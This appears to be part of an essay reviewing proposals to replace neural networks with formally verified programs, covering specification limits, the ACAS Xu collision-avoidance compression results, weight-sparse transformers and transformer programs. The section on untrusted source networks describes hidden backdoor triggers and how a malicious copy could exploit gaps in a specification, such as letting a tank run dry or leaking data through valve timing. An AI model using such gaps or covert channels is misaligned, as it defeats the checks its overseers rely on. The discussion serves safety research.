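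Dickson says advocates of this approach believe they can guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI in the physical world. Martinez Suñe objects in a comment on the post that a specification may refer to the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a position between the two in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcoming formal verification as part of a portfolio but complaining that many papers "substantially over-claim". Tegmark, for example, over-claims when he says that the ten-bit addition proof covers all numbers.

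People are the hardest part of the world to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes describing them by a set of possible behaviors and requiring a proof that holds for every behavior in the set. The tank proof does this by assuming people may draw any amount of water at any time, which works because nothing they do at the tap can cause an overflow. But if a self-driving car's model allows pedestrians to jump in front of the car at any moment, no controller can provably avoid every collision, and if the model excludes such jumps, the proof does not cover them. For cars, the framework therefore adds monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules for when they do not.

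It also argues that the most dangerous systems, those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't supply a model that a verifier can use. An AI's predictions may exist only in its weights, and someone would first have to move them into an explicit form. This step again depends on the second premise, applied to knowledge of the world instead of a skill.

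### Properties that nobody can state formally

A proof can also be irrelevant because the specification requires the wrong thing. A controller that never adds water meets the tank's specification. An engineer can easily fix this by adding a minimum level to the specification, along with a limit on how fast people draw water. Mayer doubts that a similar fix will work for the most important requirements. An engineer can specify a chess program completely because the rules define the game, but nobody knows how to write "humans should not be killed" in a formal language, or even how to refer to a human in one.

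*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a measurable proxy for harm may track people's judgments well in ordinary situations but diverge from them once a capable system optimizes for it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the framework, asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental as well as practical. Part of Young's case is a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools still settle many useful cases.

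The usual reply is to begin with properties that people can state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. It also recommends specifying whole systems instead of their parts. Nobody can formally define what a camera image of a pedestrian looks like, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. AI could also help, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results, so that people can decide which result they prefer.

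These targets are worthwhile, but they give limited support to re-implementation. Programmers already know how to write a login check, so a neural network has nothing to discover there. Re-implementation adds something only where a network has learned a skill that people could not program, but people can still state what the result must satisfy. Matrix multiplication meets both conditions, as do many control tasks, where a requirement such as "the pendulum stays within 23 degrees" is easy to write down but harder to achieve well. For conversation, medical advice or management, people can formalize only fragments of what they want. The commenter who raised human psychology also asks what fraction of economically valuable work can be formally verified, and nobody has a good estimate.

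### When nobody trusts the source network

The 2023 proposal is meant to work even if the network that supplied the algorithm is hostile, and it does for the proven property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that someone could hide a trigger in a network in a way that is cryptographically hard to detect, so that no amount of testing would reveal it. A proof that the tank never overflows covers every gauge reading, including any that might serve as a trigger, so it holds whether the network's developers were careless or the network itself tried to deceive them.

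The copy may do anything the specification doesn't rule out. The rule against overflow, for example, lets the controller add water or not at every level up to 90. Without invalidating the proof, a malicious copy could let the tank run dry on the day of a fire. It could also send messages by choosing each minute whether to open the valve, which amounts to 1,440 bits a day, enough for a password or a short text.

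How much room a proof leaves for hidden behavior depends on the specification. A specification for binary addition fixes every answer, so it leaves almost no room for hidden behavior in the program's output. It may still leave open the program's running time, memory use, or handling of invalid inputs. A safety rule for a controller usually excludes a few disastrous outcomes and permits any other behavior.

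A copy trained by imitation probably lacks any trigger that its examples left out, but an untrusted model that writes the program itself can look for gaps in the specification and exploit them deliberately. Developers can respond by specifying more. If they require the valve to open whenever the level is below 50 and stay shut otherwise, the controller has no freedom left, but they would no longer need the network for a rule that simple. For a skill they cannot specify so fully, they can require the program to be short enough for a person to read, or have a second system rewrite it to remove arbitrary choices. Either precaution brings back some of the human judgment that the proof checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

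## What re-implementation costs in performance

Few developers will adopt a copy that does the job much worse than the network, however good its proof is. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no such loss. If verified software replicates what powerful networks do, they write, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". Their argument runs as follows:

1. After training, a network is only one way of carrying out a computation in parallel.
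2. Traditional software can carry out computations about as efficiently on the same kind of hardware.
3. So once someone has a good algorithm, the network has no advantage left.

They add that networks already do worse than older methods on some basic tasks, such as interpolating between data points when there are only a few variables.

The claim applies only to software that replicates the network's functions. Such software has no loss in task performance by definition, so the claim is mostly about efficiency, its second step. That step may hold for some algorithms but not others. The claim does not address how much is lost when the copy is only partly successful, as most copies so far have been.

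### Several costs under one name

A copy can match the network in one respect and be worse in another. A decision tree for the parity of 30 bits makes no mistakes, but it needs over a billion leaves. An evaluation therefore has to separate task performance from size, which is the memory the copy needs, and from speed, which depends on the hardware as well as the program. A copy may also lose range, meaning that it does fewer things than the network did. Extracting the copy also costs money for labour and computing.

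The table collects the losses measured with the methods described so far.

| Method | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER's decision trees | No loss on Atari Pong, 4% less on half-cheetah | Reward |
| INTERPRETER's Python programs | As good as the network or better on six of eight Atari games, failure on two walking robots | Reward |
| MAVIPER's trees for teams | At least 75% of the original performance in most settings | Task performance |
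| Trees for five drones | All three targets captured in 43.8% of runs, against 48.2% | Success rate |
| Racing programs built from a sketch | Completed laps, but performed less well than the network | Driving |
| Automata from queries | No overall figure, but some automata grew beyond 30,000 states | Size |
| MIPS | Correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks | Range |
| Discrete Transformer | Correct programs for 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Range |
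| Decompilation to RASP | 80% to 100% agreement on eight algorithmic tasks | Fidelity |
| Python in place of 25% of attention patterns | Perplexity 16% higher at best | Prediction |
| Game simulators written by a language model | At least as good as the model in nine of ten games | Strength of play |

These figures have no common scale. A tree that earns 4% less reward is not equivalent to one that disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, because those disagreements might be harmless or might end every run. The studies also started from different sets of networks. The MIPS figure counts failures, whereas the RASP figure covers only tasks on which a network had generalized to longer inputs. Some copies had help that the network lacked. The Pong tree, for example, received the ball's position, while the network worked from the screen. The attention programs replaced only one part of the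 model. Averaging the rows would therefore be meaningless, and they contain very little information about speed or labour.

### A network that engineers wanted for running

Neural networks can help with storage as well as learning. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers worked out what it should do using an optimization method called dynamic programming, and stored the result in a table. They turned to neural networks because the table was too big.

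Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table that scores five pieces of advice in each of 120 million situations: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Even after engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180, the table took up over 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and to fit on older ones the table would have to shrink to less than about 120 megabytes.

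The researchers first tried decision trees, which are easier to verify than neural networks. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in 2%.

The network was small, but it took 50 times as long as looking up the answer in the table. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, each for one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would be at the same height. Only one network runs at a time, which cut the time to 0.97 times that of the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, though the difference could be due to chance. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks of this kind.

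*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) showed that a binary decision diagram can represent the table compactly and exactly. For the previous eight years, a network had seemed clearly the best form for execution. A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree in which each test reads one bit of the input, except that identical subtrees are stored only once. It suits this table because the advice is usually the same in neighboring situations. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. For one of the table's five parts, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

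| Form | Memory for all five parts | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Table, with scores | 4,720 MB | Exact |
| Neural networks | about 2.5 MB | Approximate |
| Binary decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | Exact |

The table is large partly because it includes the scores, which the diagrams leave out. The researchers estimate that a fair comparison would divide the table's size by ten. The diagrams would still be about 40 times smaller, and they fit easily within the 120-megabyte limit.

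The diagrams also ran faster than the networks. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average and a network took 1.58. On four small boards of the kind that might go into a drone, the diagrams were between 25 and 70 times faster. These timings deserve some caution. The averages are more plausible than the shortest time reported for a network on the desktop, 9 nanoseconds, which is far too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications the network has to do.

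Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the small networks with the table. In situations that call for a turn, the networks matched the table's advice only 57% to 70% of the time. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for their single large network. The difference may come from the size of the networks or from different versions of the table. In either case, the average error did not reflect this weakness in the situations that matter most. Because the diagrams are exact, the researchers could also check the table itself, and found that four of ten properties that earlier work had proposed for the networks fail in at least one part of the table.

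The diagrams can handle only one intruder because they don't store scores. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them to choose its advice. Adding the scores to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits and make them substantially larger. The networks keep the scores, and in one simulation they guided ten aircraft safely around each other.

This result supports the second step of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, since traditional software ran at least as efficiently as the network on the part of the task it covered. It doesn't show that anyone can extract such software from a network, because the researchers built the diagrams from the table. The decision trees of 2018 also show that a natural choice of verifiable form can perform badly. Only a different form, chosen to suit the structure of the problem, removed the loss.

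### Transformers made to be readable

Language has no table of correct answers, so researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit connected to just a few others.

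To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Two units detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

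With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, so increasing a model's size can recover part of the loss. But the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

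The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this is due to training methods, which could improve, and the rest is due to hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion for everything else. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, so they can't use the faster rate. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close the gap, because connections to individual weights take up space on the chip. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

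This is a problem for the assumption that other ways of computing are about as efficient as a network. Today's AI chips are fastest at the operations that ordinary networks use, so a copy that performs the same number of operations in an irregular pattern will run much more slowly than the network. A copy that needs far fewer operations can still be faster, as the collision avoidance diagrams were.

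A developer could also use a sparse model only to discover algorithms, then run them as ordinary programs. The nine connections of the quotation mark circuit amount to about one line of code. This would eliminate the cost of running the sparse model, but the developer would still have to pay to train it. If an ordinary model costs $100 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost at least $10 billion.

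Reading the circuits also takes labour. Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. If a language model had 10,000 such circuits, one person would need about 40 working years to study them all. AI could do much of this work, which may become easier to automate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

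### Transformers that are programs from the start

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted transformers so that each one corresponds to a program. Each attention head reads named variables, either copies a value from a single position or counts matches, and stores the result under a new name. After training, a fixed procedure turns the network into Python code that computes exactly the same function, so any loss in performance happens during training.

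The programs lost little accuracy on short inputs. With lists of up to eight symbols, or strings of up to 16 brackets, they exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks, including sorting. Their lowest accuracy was 76%, on listing symbols in order of frequency. Ordinary transformers were better on most tasks, and the gap grew as the inputs became longer and more varied, reaching over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

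Friedman and colleagues think the main cause is training, not the form of the programs. For many of the tasks, a person can write a perfect program that obeys the same restrictions, but training fails to find it. A hand-written sorter needs two layers and one attention head, while the best learned one used three layers with eight heads each. Another learned sorter translates to about 300 lines of Python full of rules of thumb. When filling the first places, one of its heads checks whether the list contains a 1, and for later places it checks for a 4.

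Tegmark and Omohundro's account of learning explains why this happens. Networks learn through tiny changes to their parameters. A discrete choice, such as which variable name to use, can't change gradually, so training has to approximate it with probabilities and slowly make it definite. The more a network resembles a program during training, the more it loses the ability to learn through small changes, which was the reason to use a network. Extracting a program after training avoids this loss, but someone then has to decode a network whose training did nothing to keep it easy to interpret.

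The restricted model did beat an ordinary transformer on one task, finding the names of people, places and organizations in news reports. It scored 76.1 and the transformer 70.5 on a measure that combines how many of the labels were right with how many of the names were found. Giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. Both models were small, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so the result is encouraging for small models trained on little data but is no evidence about large ones.

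Later versions have relaxed some of the restrictions. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs, as still limited to a fixed range of values, whereas their own Discrete Transformer can store any number. They also observed that their network learns to do its task before all its choices become definite. For any of these programs, accuracy per symbol can be higher than accuracy on full answers. A program that gets each of 16 symbols right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets only 85% of its full answers right.

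### When the copy does better

A re-implementation can also outperform the original network. In *Discovering symbolic models from deep learning with inductive biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks, which compute a "message" for each pair of objects that affect each other and add up the messages. They then searched for short formulas that reproduce the messages. One network learned to predict the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures in space. The formula they extracted from it predicted more accurately than the network on data unlike the training data.

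This is probably because a short formula can fit few of the quirks of a particular dataset. That helps when the true relationship is also short, as is common in physics, but it is a disadvantage when the relationship is complicated.

Exact programs have a similar advantage on long inputs, where networks often make errors. Two examples are the two-state automaton for parity and the three-line program in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that finds the most frequent letter.

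One circuit that Gao and colleagues decoded shows where such errors come from. The network must close a list in a piece of code with either one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the network answers correctly. After 100 tokens, two brackets give only 0.02, so the network wrongly closes the nested list with one bracket. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it by making lists longer. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed in the same way.

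A program that counts brackets instead of averaging them would work at any length. But a faithful copy of the circuit would average them too, and fail just as the network does. To improve on the network, a person or an AI has to recognize what the circuit is for and correct it, which is easy with brackets because the right answer is well known.

Neural networks can also improve on the source they copy, as programs can, when the new form fits the problem better. Julian and colleagues' first network was a copy of a table, and in 1.5 million simulated encounters it had about 18% fewer near collisions than the table. The table gives the advice for the nearest stored situation, while the network's output varies smoothly between situations, which suits the geometry of flight.

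### Moving the facts into a database

A complete re-implementation of a language model could be enormous because the model has learned so much. Tegmark suggests that developers move the facts into a database to keep the part that needs a proof small. He has in mind a model with roughly one trillion parameters, and one example he gives of stored facts is a map of the world that his group found inside the language model Llama 2.

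Even if he is right about the proportions, the part that would still have to be turned into code may be large. If 99% of a trillion parameters store facts, the other 10 billion do something else. That is over 70 times the size of VGG16, the image classifier for which today's tools can prove only limited properties.

A more basic objection is that facts may not be separable from processing. To use a fact, a model has to identify the questions that require it, however they are worded. Many facts are also part of the processing. For example, a program needs the fact that "bank" can mean the side of a river to interpret some sentences. If that fact moves to a database, the program's behavior depends on the database, and a proof about the program has to account for that.

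Research on the weights of ordinary transformers somewhat supports the objection. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* cites earlier findings that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Removing the weights that store a fact could therefore damage other abilities. Sparse training reduces this overlap, but Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across units that also did other work. Some evidence points the other way, since researchers have located and edited individual facts in language models. But editing a fact in place doesn't show that the weights involved have no other function.

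Separating memorized facts from the rest of the network has worked on a small scale when researchers designed it in from the beginning. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models a table of about 4.2 million entries, one for each pair of tokens, that records how likely one token is to follow the other. The rest of the network then did not have to memorize these frequencies, and predictions improved. Each entry is easy to interpret. But word-pair frequencies are about the simplest facts a language model learns, and looking them up requires no understanding of the text.

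The name-finding program of Friedman and colleagues describes each of its 10,000 words by four variables with 32 possible values each, and a separate set of rules uses these descriptions. One rule makes the label "location" more likely if the previous word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In". The same group contains "Saturday" and "match", so the rule also applies after those words, which nobody would have intended. A verifier could prove that the program always looks up the previous word's group without using the list of words in that group. But to prove anything about which names the program labels as places, it would need the whole table of words as well as the rules.

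These designs suggest that developers who want a separate store of facts should build one into the model before training, as with discrete messages between drones. They don't show how to remove the facts from an existing language model. The database also needs checking. Even if a proof shows that a medical program always reports the dose listed for a drug, the program will report a wrong dose if the list contains one.
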